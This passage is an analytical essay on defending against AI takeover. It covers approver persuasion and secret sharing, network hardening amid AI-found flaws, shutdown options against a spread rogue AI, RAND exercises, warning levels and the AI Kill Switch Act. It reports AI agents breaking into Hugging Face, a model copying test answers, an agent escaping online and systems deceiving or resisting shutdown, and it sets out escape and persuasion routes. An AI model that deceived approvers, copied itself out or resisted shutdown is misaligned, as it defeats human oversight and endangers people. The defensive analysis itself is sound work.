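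The results of 2026 weaken the step in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis where Alice and Bob adopt post-quantum algorithms, but they don't affect the last step. Defenders can reduce their exposure without using one-time pads. They can combine two ciphers that depend on different problems, so that an attacker has to solve both. They can also deliver a 256-bit AES key by hand. The key is only 32 bytes long but can protect a great deal of traffic, and delivering it by hand avoids relying on lattice or factoring problems. This method would still fail if a superintelligence found a serious weakness in AES.

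### Five people and one secret

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe people as "side channels", meaning ways to get around a protocol without breaking it. An AI that can't decrypt someone's message may still be able to persuade that person to read it out. But they argue that persuasion might fail or be detected, and that defenders can require several people to approve a sensitive action.

Suppose five people must all approve, and AIvan has a 20% chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it persuades all five in one attempt is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about one in 3,100. But if it can make a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00032)^1000, or about 27%.

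AIvan is unlikely to get a thousand attempts if the people who refuse also report it. Suppose each person who refuses has an even chance of reporting the approach, and the first report stops any further attempts. About 92% of attempts would then produce a report, and AIvan's chance of ever succeeding would be about one in 2,900, barely higher than on the first attempt. Teaching staff to report strange requests, and acting on those reports, could do more than adding a sixth approver.

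The assumption of independence is harder to defend. The five approvers probably work for the same organisation, had the same training and read the same screens. If AIvan forges an emergency that would convince any reasonable person, all five may approve. Even if only one attempt in a hundred is that convincing, the chance of success per attempt is at least 1%, about thirty times higher than calculated. We can't tell how often this would happen from the trials of AI persuasion described earlier, because nobody in them was guarding anything. Approvers would be more independent if they worked in different organisations and had to confirm the facts from different sources, for example by phoning the site or visiting it.

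If five people give their approval by clicking a button on the same server, an intruder with administrator rights over that server may be able to proceed without persuading any of them. Secret sharing solves this part of the problem with the mathematics of the one-time pad. To split a key among five people, an engineer gives four of them random strings of bits and gives the fifth the string that produces the key when combined with the other four. Any four of the strings reveal nothing about the key, so an intruder who has only four cannot calculate the missing one, however intelligent it is.

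Losing one share would lock everyone out permanently, so organisations usually prefer a scheme in which any three of the five shares can rebuild the key. Two shares still reveal nothing about the key, but AIvan has to persuade only three people. If each person still has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least three agree is about 5.8%, or 180 times the chance that all five do. An organisation has to weigh the risk of being locked out in an emergency against the risk of being deceived. Once people have rebuilt the key on a computer, that computer needs protecting too.

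### What the critics get right

Critics of the RAND hypothesis object that humans have already defeated several of the safeguards it relies on. Their best example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, after it had been spreading for about a year. It infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had an air gap. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and the companies whose software the worm had exploited released fixes and removal tools.

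Stuxnet shows that an air gap alone will not stop a determined attacker. It also weakens the case for relying on barriers to delay an attack, because a delay helps only if someone notices the attack. But the air gap did limit the attackers, who couldn't direct the worm from outside once it was in the plant. An AI system would face the same difficulty. It could send in a small program with instructions prepared in advance, but a model with a terabyte of weights would be much harder to get in, and little of the hardware inside would be able to run it.

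The critics also point out that people hold the keys. This is true of every method in this section, including the one-time pad, whose proof assumes that AIvan doesn't have the key. Requiring several approvers and using secret sharing both reduce the problem, and the calculations above suggest that the reduction is large against an AI that has to persuade people one at a time. These measures don't remove the problem, and they are practical only for a small number of very important decisions, because a hospital, for example, couldn't function if five people had to approve every prescription.

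A more basic objection is that a takeover doesn't have to involve learning secrets. To stop a water pump, an AI would need the pump to carry out its command. Cryptography helps here, because a pump can be built to accept only commands with a valid digital signature, which the AI could not forge without the key or a break in the signature scheme. But the signature shows only who approved a command, and someone may have approved a harmful one by mistake. It also doesn't help if faults in the pump's software let an intruder bypass the check.

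The critics are right that a superintelligence might discover new physics that makes current limits irrelevant. Such a discovery would not affect the counting argument behind the one-time pad, but it might make it possible to read a key kept in a shielded room. Engineers can't test a safeguard against unknown physics, but they can keep fewer secrets in fewer places, so they have less to protect if one of their assumptions turns out to be wrong.

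The hypothesis therefore holds only for messages between prepared people, encrypted copies of data, and a few decisions that nobody should be able to make alone. But someone has to install the safeguards first, and the critics' remaining objection is that this takes years.

The replacement of RSA supports them. Researchers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break it, yet the US government's formal deadline for older encryption of this kind is 2030, according to CyberScoop. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the National Security Agency warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If they later break the encryption, they can read what they have stored, even if the systems that sent it have since been upgraded. The agency also warns that some equipment on sale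 today may be impossible to secure later, so organisations that buy it now may have to replace it before it wears out.

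## Can the networks we have be hardened in time?

Organisations are slow to replace RSA encryption because they have to find and change it in millions of systems, and nearly every other security improvement is slow for the same reason. Engineers know how to build software that is much harder to break into than most of what hospitals, banks and power companies run. They could probably protect a few vital systems very well within several years. Most networks will take longer, and AI already finds flaws faster than people repair them.

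### Why real networks are weaker than they need to be

Much of the software in use is old. A hospital may own a scanner that works only with an operating system that its maker stopped fixing years ago, and a new scanner costs far more than a new computer. Even when a fix exists, organisations can take months to install it. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts in England's health service, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used.

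Programs also share components. Developers build on code from hundreds of other projects, downloaded from public collections called registries, so one flaw can affect thousands of products. Volunteers often have to make the repairs. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that volunteers do most of the security repair for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Gascón's group, which publishes official notices of these flaws, stopped work for three weeks from September 17 so its members could rest, but still published a record 34 notices that month.

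A repair to a shared component doesn't reach everyone at once. On November 23, an intruder ran commands on the servers of Hex.pm, a registry for two programming languages. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Package Management* that the registry's operators replaced all six servers within 13 minutes and found the stored code unchanged, though the intruder may have read email addresses and scrambled passwords. One team could protect every user because it ran the servers, but when thousands of companies have copied a faulty component into their own products, each has to install the repair itself. Some never receive one, because developers may repair the current version of a program but not the older releases that customers run. Bressers (2026) discusses this problem in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*.

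Industrial equipment is even harder to secure. Control computers in power stations and chemical plants may stay in service for decades, and operators may have to wait until the whole plant stops for maintenance to update them. Many of these devices carry out any command they receive, because their designers assumed that nobody outside the plant could send one.

### What each measure removes

| Measure | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
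|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Most errors in how a program uses memory | Mistakes in the program's logic | Rewriting old code |
| Formal verification | Behaviour that breaks the specification | Errors in the specification or the hardware | Expert labour |
| Network segments | Easy movement between machines | Damage within a segment | Staff time and inconvenience |
| Limited permissions | Powers that an account doesn't need | Misuse of the powers it does need | Constant upkeep |
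| Second proof of identity | Most logins with a stolen password | Users whom an intruder tricks into approving a login | A short delay at login |

In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program write outside its own memory, which an attacker may be able to use to run commands. Microsoft and the developers of Google's Chrome browser have each attributed about 70% of their serious flaws to such mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them. After Google began writing new Android code mainly in memory-safe languages, the share of Android's flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google left most of the old code alone because new code contained most of the flaws. Leaving it alone may be less safe now that AI systems can search old code cheaply.

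Formal verification removes more flaws but takes more work. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Linux has about 40 million lines. At the same rate, verifying all of it would take about 90,000 person-years, and probably more because large programs are harder to reason about.

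However, engineers don't have to verify everything. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. The makers of one test vehicle, an unmanned helicopter, rebuilt its software around the seL4 kernel. In a 2015 trial, professional hackers were given control of the part that ran the camera and six weeks to reach the flight controls, but they failed. The camera software could stay unverified because the kernel isolated it from the critical software.

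AI has begun to reduce the labour of verification. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in Moon and Varshney's work on agents, described earlier. If that continues, verified components could become cheap enough to use in pumps and hospital equipment. People would still have to check that each specification matches what they want, and replace the equipment already installed.

Segments and limited permissions are useful sooner because they also protect machines that nobody can repair. A hospital with 2,000 computers could divide them into 20 segments of 100, so that an intruder who took over one would still have to break into the others. The old scanner could have its own segment and permission to send images to one server. The main burden is staff time, since doctors move between wards, suppliers need access, and every exception weakens the barrier. The AI Security Institute's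 Zero Energy test also showed that the best models can defeat good security settings when nobody is monitoring them, so someone has to monitor for attempts to cross between segments.

None of this stops an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only what that account allows. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that a second proof of identity reduced the risk of someone taking over a business account by about 99%. A second proof is also one of the cheapest measures, yet many organisations still don't require it everywhere.

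### Why defenders might win

Defenders can test their code before anyone else sees it, and each repair removes a flaw for good. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks these advantages will eventually let defenders win. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

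Buterin expects developers to run AI tools that find flaws, or prove their absence, on every program before release. An attacker with equally good tools would then find few flaws to exploit. He accepts that an attacker would find many at first if no one else had such a tool. He also expects some flaws to survive, because people's intentions are hard to write down and companies will put new features ahead of security in unimportant software. But he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

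The argument about repairs is sound for a program that doesn't change, since such a program has a finite number of flaws. His claim about vital systems is less convincing. The hospital pump described earlier, which gave a double dose because a nurse fitted a larger syringe, was a vital system with a flaw of intention. Unimportant software also often shares a network with important software.

In April 2026, Anthropic began a programme to give defenders a head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners with early access to its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla has paid staff, owns the code and can update users' browsers automatically, so Firefox is close to what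 Buterin has in mind.

Volunteer projects have fared much worse. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. To its knowledge, developers had repaired 629 of them, or about 12%. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but that figure presumably leaves out the many flaws still unrepaired.

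VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher count, with only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. That rate, about 0.6%, understates how often projects fix the flaws reported to them, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Still, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes.

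Some of the reports also waste the time of volunteers, who have to work out which warnings deserve their attention before they can start repairs. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the severity ratings that Anthropic's model and the software's developers gave to the same flaws. The model rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way.

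### Why attackers might still win

A defender has to find every important flaw because an attacker needs only one. If a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers repair 99% of them, ten remain. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the developers repair 99.9%, one flaw remains and the attacker's chance falls to 20%. The last few repairs can therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success more than the first several hundred.

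Barriers make those last repairs even more valuable. If an attacker has to get through three such programs in turn, and the chances of getting through each are independent, ten flaws in each program give the attacker a 71% chance of success. With one flaw in each, the chance falls to 0.8%. Against an attacker this good, dividing up a network therefore helps a great deal if its systems have almost no flaws, but little if they are badly flawed.

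Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario that Buterin criticised, doubts that defenders would have enough time. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack, but fears it would lose if it were six months behind a hostile one. Tom Davidson replied in the post's discussion that six months matters little when an AI takeover would need years of building physical infrastructure. That reply is weaker for networks, because an attacker can copy software in minutes without building factories first.

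Abram Demski raised a different problem in the same discussion. AI systems would supply the defensive tools, and if the best systems were all hostile, they could withhold the tools or provide poor ones. Machine-checked proofs would avoid this problem, but only for defences that people can specify precisely.

Yudkowsky commented there that people rarely build defences before a disaster, and often fail to build them afterwards. Glasswing is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic gave defenders the model before releasing it generally. But the head start went to 50 organisations and does little for the millions outside the programme.

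Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* points out that AI attackers can be dangerous without surpassing the best human hackers, just by working faster or attacking more targets at once. They also give ordinary criminals abilities that used to be rare. The essay predicts that AI will help defenders too, and concludes that nobody knows which side will benefit more. For now, attackers seem to. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

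### The wait between repair and installation

A simple calculation illustrates where defenders lose most of their time. Suppose AI tools find ten flaws a week in the software a hospital uses. Developers take two weeks on average to repair each one, and the hospital takes another 12 weeks to install the repair. The number of flaws waiting at each stage is the number arriving each week multiplied by the average wait, so 20 are waiting to be repaired and 120 are waiting for the hospital to install the repair. The two-week figure is Anthropic's average, and the other inputs are invented.

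| Situation | Awaiting repair | Repaired but not installed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to repair, 12 to install | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Developers repair twice as fast | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Hospital installs twice as fast | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Hospital installs in one week | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Equipment waits for a yearly shutdown | 20 | 260 | 280 |
| AI finds flaws twice as fast | 40 | 240 | 280 |

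Doubling the speed of repair removes only ten of the 140 known flaws, while doubling the speed of installation removes 60. Flaws whose repairs are out but not installed are also more dangerous than those not yet repaired. Before a repair comes out, perhaps only the finder and the developers know about the flaw. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this.

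Finding flaws faster leaves the hospital with more known flaws for a while, as the last row shows, but it also gives attackers less time to find them first. If the software had 1,000 flaws and developers added no new ones, the tools would find them all in 50 weeks instead of 100. Each flaw would still be exposed for 14 weeks after its discovery. Buterin's argument is about the period after this work is finished, and most of the danger comes before then.

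The calculation also assumes that developers keep up with new flaws. If they could repair only eight a week while ten arrived, the queue would grow by two a week and pass 100 within a year, however quickly the hospital installed the repairs. Many open-source projects seem to be in that position. Their users need faster installation, but they also need more people to repair flaws or AI that is better at repairing them.

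### October's flaws and November's outages

A test came on October 21, 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). They had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). A team at the security company Calif, working with AI, then developed attacks that worked.

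Organisations have lists of flaws they left unrepaired because they seemed too hard to exploit. PHP2Shell suggests they should review those lists, because a decision that was reasonable in 2024 may be wrong once attackers have better models.

Word of the flaws got out early. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before patches were available. Operators around the world hurried to install the patches. On October 30, Whittaker described a wave of mass website hacks as "largely averted".

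This is good news for defenders, and it fits the calculation, since exposure should be small when people install repairs in days instead of months. But it is hard to know how much the rush achieved, because a successful defence and a false alarm would look much the same afterwards. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Skilled intruders may also have broken in without anyone noticing.

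People also cannot treat every flaw as an emergency. One November bulletin, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, lists 318 fixes from the software company Atlassian and 204 for Chrome, among many others. That same month, Calif announced that AI had helped it find a flaw in Java, another of the world's most widely used programming languages, and American authorities urged organisations to install the fix.

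Rushed repairs can also cause outages. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit organizations including Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs made after the PHP alert, saying they had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks gave a similar explanation for their own problems.

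The other outages are weaker evidence. The government and the companies said nothing linked the outages or pointed to a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI was not involved in its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, well before the PHP alert. Together, the cases show that changes to complicated systems sometimes break them, and that organisations are now making many more changes.

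The hospital would have to weigh this risk too. It installs ten repairs a week, or 520 a year. If one untested repair in 500 causes an outage, it should expect about one outage a year. Two weeks of testing might reduce the rate to one in 5,000, or about one outage every ten years, but would leave 20 more known flaws open at any time. A better compromise is to install each repair on a few machines first, watch them for a day, and keep a quick way to undo the change. This works well for office computers but badly for a power station with one control system and no spare.

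### Attack tools that nobody can recall

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can block requests for help with an attack and close the accounts of people who keep trying. It can't do this when others run the model themselves, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train away its refusals. A developer that wants to limit misuse therefore has to act before publishing the weights.

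Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that copied test answers from a public website. The company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then tested how often the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

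Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would make little difference to an attacker. An attacker with two suitable flaws to try, and an independent chance of success with each, would succeed with at least one about 96% of the time instead of 99%. The model's general improvement far outweighed the effect of the missing material. Someone with enough hardware could also try to train the missing skills back in. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have kept such abilities from attackers.

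Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, for example by letting small teams examine code that nobody has reviewed for years. It also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Buterin makes a broader case for spreading AI widely, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one party gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agrees that if Buterin is right, opposing open-source AI becomes riskier.

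These are good reasons not to leave the best tools with a few companies, but they don't remove the problem of timing. An attacker can use a new open-weight model on the day it comes out, while a defender who uses it to find a flaw still has to wait for a repair and then install it. Developers can offset this by giving defenders closed models first, as Anthropic did. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind closed ones, the gap the AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, defenders would have a head start of roughly that length. That would be enough time to repair Firefox, but a power station that stops once a year for maintenance might not install any repairs in that time.

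## Could an AI that had already spread be stopped?

If hardening comes too late, people will have to stop an AI system that is already running on machines they don't control. They could probably stop it while it ran in a few places they could identify. Once copies were running in many countries, no published method would reliably remove them, and the methods with the widest reach would do enormous harm to people.

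### While the system is still in a few places

The simplest measures are local. Staff can revoke the accounts an AI system is using, disconnect part of a network, or cut the power to a data centre. Such measures were enough in July 2026. CNAS (2026), an American security research organisation, reports that Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, fixed the flaws involved and informed law enforcement. OpenAI could also switch off the model.

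Local measures are enough if people know where the system is running, can get the owners of those machines to act, and haven't missed any copies. These conditions will often hold early on, because a large model needs specialised hardware. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a small window between a capable system becoming independent and building up spare hardware. That window could be very short. Copying a one-terabyte model out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less time than OpenAI needed to stop the agent that got online in September.

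Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 includes anything up to closing a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of essential infrastructure such as electricity. An incident too big for Class 0 would probably involve many data centres rather than two or three, because copies would already have spread or many agents would be acting together. Officials might therefore have to go straight from a small response to a very large one.

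The right response also depends on whether the AI systems resist being shut down. Suppose trading agents at several banks start reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow. Disconnecting them ends the problem, so an automatic circuit breaker would work well, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher thinks organisations could install such breakers now with little political difficulty. A hostile system would try again as soon as it was reconnected, so people would have to keep each restriction in place until they had confirmed that the system was gone. Automatic triggers also suit the largest shutdowns poorly, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

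### Nuclear explosions in space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers three measures that might have global reach and that one country might carry out alone at short notice. Local measures are outside its scope.

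The most drastic of the three is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could ruin small components connected to it.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its contiguous territory that strongly. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover after each one, and Vermeer doesn't know how long that takes.

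Even then, the AI system might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may offer similar protection, so the pulse might wreck the power grid but leave the chips working. Losing the grid could stop an AI system that had no other source of electricity, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and the people trying to fight the system. The pulse would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

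A smaller attack on a known set of data centres would need far fewer weapons, but people who know which data centres to hit can usually cut the power to them instead. The pulse would therefore almost never be the best choice, and Vermeer doubts that it is viable.

### Turning off the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop an AI system from copying itself further and to keep its copies from coordinating. No one can do this with a single switch. By Vermeer's count, the internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange information about the destinations they can reach. A small group of backbone operators connects the other networks. If all of these operators withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find other routes through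 smaller networks.

The American government would have more influence over the domain name system, which translates names such as a hospital's web address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, other computers would keep using stored records for about a day before most lookups failed. An AI system could keep a list of the numbers. People need the names much more than computers do, so shutting down the root servers might hinder the defenders more than the AI.

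Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for an AI to get around, but also much harder to do. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 submarine cables. Traffic is concentrated in some places, and by one estimate 50% to 70% of it passed through data centres in a single Virginia county in 2016. Closing the busiest sites would slow the internet a great deal, but satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

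A partial shutdown would still make it harder for a large model to spread. If it cut the one-gigabit connection to a hundredth of its speed, sending a terabyte of weights would take about nine days instead of 2.2 hours. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, since short messages can get through even a very slow connection. Meanwhile, payments, traffic control and many industrial systems would fail or work badly, and people would have to organise their response without the internet.

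### Sending AI after AI

The third measure is to release AI tools that fight the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it wherever it has spread. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are highly speculative.

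Hunter AIs and digital vermin could also make things worse. Both would have to break into computers and keep running there, which is what people fear from the rogue AI. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted rogue AI, but removing the restrictions might turn the hunter into a second rogue AI. Designers could build an off switch into the digital vermin, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

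Defenders would probably have far more hardware than the AI that had spread, and could run a hunter AI on whole data centres. This might make up for the hunter's restrictions, if computing power matters enough in such a contest.

Hugging Face reports that it detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI, one modest real case of AI being useful against AI. But finding an intruder on one's own network is much easier to supervise than breaking into strangers' computers to delete an AI.

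### Why a shutdown would not remove it

Turning off the internet leaves the AI's weights on the drives that hold them, and copies on machines that still have power can keep running. Vermeer therefore treats a shutdown as a way to contain the AI, and notes that people would have to remove it by other means. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, warns that reconnecting too early would undo the containment.

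A simple calculation shows how thorough the search would have to be. Suppose copies exist in 1,000 places when the shutdown begins, and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would miss about ten. If the number of copies then doubled every week after people restored the network, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, the searchers would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one.

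People could be nearly certain of stopping the AI only if they replaced the computers and network equipment or kept the restrictions in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose either option unless the harm had come close to threatening humanity's survival. A cheaper precaution is to restart systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions and restore the rest only after checks.

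Preparation would make a long shutdown easier to bear. A hospital with its own power, a stock of medicines and a way to work on paper could manage for some time without a network. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one if they know the harm will be manageable, and that preparation might also deter an AI system that is considering a takeover. The first argument is stronger, because deterrence works only on a system that considers the consequences, and Gruetzemacher also thinks a system about to be replaced might take large risks.

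### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

Somebody also has to decide which of these measures to use. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how a government might make that decision. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025, for two hours each time, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president in a national security crisis.

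At the start, the players learned that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The players now learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories for unknown reasons.

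In the first half, the players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for further action around Taiwan, but they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly against a rogue AI. A wrong guess in the first week could have ruined their best option for the second week. So they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

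The players found that they lacked many of the tools they wanted. They did not know how to shut down only the most dangerous machines, or what infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted experts who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI system, but most of those experts work for private companies. Some pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to one another. The players also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a response plan written before the crisis.

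All four groups thought international cooperation would be vital, and the players wanted a back channel to China that the two governments had set up in advance. China has made some preparations. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese technical committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in September 2025. A back channel would be more useful if each side had a plan and someone responsible for carrying it out.

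Many players in RAND's exercises thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real AI systems, because the researchers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread. The exercises are better evidence about the government, since people with long experience of it did not know what it could switch off.

### When to raise the alarm

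People need to know when to start an emergency plan, but Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that developers' safety policies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. They recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, consider making companies report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommended that developers write procedures for passing warnings upwards and practise them regularly. Such a procedure might have got the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026 to the managers who needed them.

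In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale of warning levels, similar to those governments use for terrorism. The scale is based on seven signs, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
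| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with measurable harm and deliberate concealment |
| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The February report took no position on the current level. The institute later placed the summer's break-ins at Level 2 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. That may be too low, because the institute listed five of the seven signs among the incidents, and two in the same system can be enough for Level 3. The incidents are also hard to place because the lower levels depend on whether a sign appears in testing or in real use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, but they broke into a real company.

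The scale also doesn't assign an action to each level. An official who learned that the world had reached Level 4 would still have to decide what to disconnect, and the institute warns that such systems may already be in wide use by then. Combining the levels with classes of response like Gruetzemacher's would give officials a starting point for that decision.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the government to have a clear legal power to order a shutdown. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was not a response to the attack, since the published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch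 Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

Under that draft, companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators.

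A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily income of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about a third of the daily income of one that earns $20 billion.

The bill applies only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, are offered to others, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Systems for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Incidents during structured testing don't count either, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. This is a serious gap, because most of the known break-ins of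 2026 happened during training or testing.

The draft's timing is another weakness, because a report 15 days later would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about five days. The draft also doesn't require shutdown rehearsals, although OpenAI's automatic stop failed when needed in September. The Department of Homeland Security could add that requirement when writing the detailed rules.

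At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which may help the bill in the next Congress if this one doesn't pass it.

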